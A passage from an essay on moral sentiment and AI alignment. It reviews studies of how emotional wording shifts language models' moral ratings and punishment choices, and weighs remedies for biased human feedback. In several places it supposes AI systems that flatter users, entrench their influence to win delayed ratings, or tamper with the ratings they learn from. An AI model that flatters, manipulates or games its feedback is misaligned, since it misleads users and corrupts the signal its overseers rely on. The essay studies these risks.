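Developers can avoid the user's partiality by having a language model rate the replies, since the model has no personal stake in the situation. But emotional words in a description may still affect its ratings.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to 4,678 short descriptions of disputed conduct, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting a dog from a shelter. One version began "Feeling joy" and another "Feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, changed the most, rising by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24.

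Saim and Jiang also used groups of four claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. When they added the same negative emotion to all four claims, another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the unreasonable ones above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups. GPT-5.1 did so in 3%. Almost any change of wording might reverse a few verdicts, so a neutral addition such as "On Tuesday" would be a useful comparison.

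Four people rated 100 of the disputed situations for comparison. Their average ratings rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones, so they did not systematically rate conduct lower because of a negative emotion. But one of the four followed the pattern typical of the models, and four people are far too few to represent human judgement. GPT-5.1's average shifts were about as small as theirs, so the contrast between people and models is convincing only for the models whose ratings shifted a lot.

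Some of the shifts may be reasonable. The emotion belonged to the person whose conduct the model was judging, so, unlike a bitter drink, it was not incidental. A father who feels joy as he cuts off his daughter's internet access may be acting out of spite, and Strawson would expect people to care about that. The models tended to find conduct more acceptable when the person felt remorse, as people often do. A model would be more clearly at fault if a user's fury at her brother made it judge him more harshly for the same conduct. Saim and Jiang's test does not cover that case, because their narrators describe only their own conduct.

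### Models that punish

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to disinterested resentment. An observer with 10 points watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of points, which varied by round from 0 to 9. Before deciding, the observer reported how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly.

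The main comparison involved 1,017 people and four language models. Each model played the game 1,017 times, each time with one person's age, gender and psychological test scores. The people punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. Cost generally affected the models less, and GPT-3.5, the oldest, punished more when punishment cost more.

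Unpleasant feelings correlated with punishment in both groups, more strongly for OpenAI's o3-mini (0.73) than for people (0.19). Asking for a report of feelings also increased punishment. Liu and colleagues conclude that states resembling emotions guide the models' decisions.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim. Asking the model to report feelings adds emotional language to the text it bases its decision on, which could make punishment more likely even without anything resembling anger. To check whether the act of reporting was responsible, the researchers had some participants answer an arithmetic question instead. The result they give is for people, who punished slightly more after reporting their feelings (*d* = 0.19).

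When a model is used as an impartial rater, its behaviour matters more than whether it feels anything. These four models, all now old, had no stake in the division, but they were much less forgiving than people who also had no stake. The two that reason step by step before answering behaved more like people than the other two did.

### What each remedy filters out

When strangers rate the replies instead of the user, the user's stake in the quarrel no longer affects the ratings. These raters are comparable to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, but they usually read only the user's account, whereas Smith's spectator saw what happened. They may also share a prejudice, like the householders who see nothing wrong with cheating servants.

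Waiting before asking for a rating filters out passing anger and the brief pleasure of praise. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A woman who sends her brother a furious letter on a system's advice may well regret it a week later, much as Darwin's explanation of remorse predicts. But waiting does not help if the system's influence lasts. Bob may be just as content with his conspiracy theories after a year. Delayed ratings could even reward a system for making its influence permanent.

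Showing raters the brother's side of the story would correct false beliefs, the only kind of mistake Westermarck thought an emotion could contain. It would not help with a rater who knows everything and doesn't care. Somebody also has to decide what to tell raters and when they know enough. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that training a system on a single "correct" reward function requires a moral decision about what is correct.

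Written principles don't change with the rater or the rater's mood. But OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the update went out. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without good tests of whether models met them. A principle such as "Do not flatter the user" also does not settle whether her brother behaved badly, and whoever applies it may fall back on their own reactions to decide.

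Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change with time and context. In their view, an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

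This would filter out wishes that have no place in the role. A losing player may want the referee to favour him, but nobody thinks a good referee would. The proposal also fits the reply to Meng, because an adviser and an editor owe the user different amounts of agreement. It partly resembles Strawson's observation that people expect different kinds of regard in different relationships, though Strawson was describing relationships between people.

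If householders negotiate the standards for a household assistant without consulting the servants, the assistant may help to cheat the servants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant stakeholders to agree on the standards, which would rule this out. But people have often disagreed about who counts, and Westermarck would have expected their answer to depend on whom they already cared about.

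### Building social drives into the system

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a different approach, in which researchers would work out how the human brain produces social drives and then build something similar into the reward function of a future AI system that learns much as a brain does. One of these drives makes it rewarding when other people seem happy, and another when they seem to approve of us. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval explains a lot about pride and why people follow norms. He offers the approach as a direction for research rather than a finished design.

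The other remedies are meant to improve the reactions that a system learns from, whereas this one would give the system something like reactions of its own. It is the proposal closest in spirit to Hume and Adam Smith, and it would have some of the same problems as their theories. A faithful copy of human sympathy would favor family and friends. A system that found approval rewarding would also have a motive to flatter. Smith thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, but a designer would have to find out how to produce the desire to deserve praise, not just the desire to receive it.

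It is also unclear whether anyone should build resentment into a system. Few people would want a powerful system that desires to make offenders suffer, particularly if it were as intolerant of a 16:14 split as the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If Westermarck was right only about how moral concepts arose, a system that feels no resentment could learn them from people who do.

### What sentimentalists and realists should aim at

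For a sentimentalist who accepts the standard claim, suitably corrected reactions are exactly what the system should learn. On this view, if a developer could collect the ratings that informed and impartial people would give, those ratings would leave out no moral facts. Choosing the corrections is then a moral question, because different corrections can give different answers, as they did for the father who rescued his own daughter instead of three strangers.

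This sentimentalist also has to decide what happens if the system changes people's reactions. If the new reactions count, a system could make cruelty right by getting everyone to approve of it. She can avoid this by appealing to people's current reactions, since most of them would be indignant at the prospect of such a change. But if current reactions always take priority, a system would also have to resist changes that people might later be glad of. She has to explain, in terms of feelings, which influences corrupt people's feelings and which educate them.

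Westermarck rejected the claim that there is a correct moral standard, so he would not have considered any set of ratings correct. He could still have told developers whose emotions had shaped their system. If the developers preferred impartial raters, he would have attributed this to their own tendency to approve of impartiality.

A realist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever anyone feels, can treat reactions only as evidence of right and wrong. Rewarding a system for approval can teach it to produce that evidence without acting rightly. The realist should therefore ask why people approved, and discount any approval that flattery would have produced whether or not the act was right. Someone who thinks that wrongness depends on whether resentment would be fitting can say much the same, because resentment can be fitting even when nobody feels it.

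But the realist has no way to measure wrongness independently of people. She can compare people's reactions with their principles and arguments, but these come from people too. In practice she would often collect the same ratings as the sentimentalist and be just as anxious to stop the system from tampering with them.

The sentimentalist and the realist would disagree about what to do once the corrections were complete. Suppose that calm, impartial and fully informed people all saw nothing wrong with children playing roughly with captive birds until the birds died. The sentimentalist would have to say that a system that learned to agree with these people had learned the truth. The realist would say that it might have learned their mistake, and would want it to remain open to arguments that none of its raters had found convincing.
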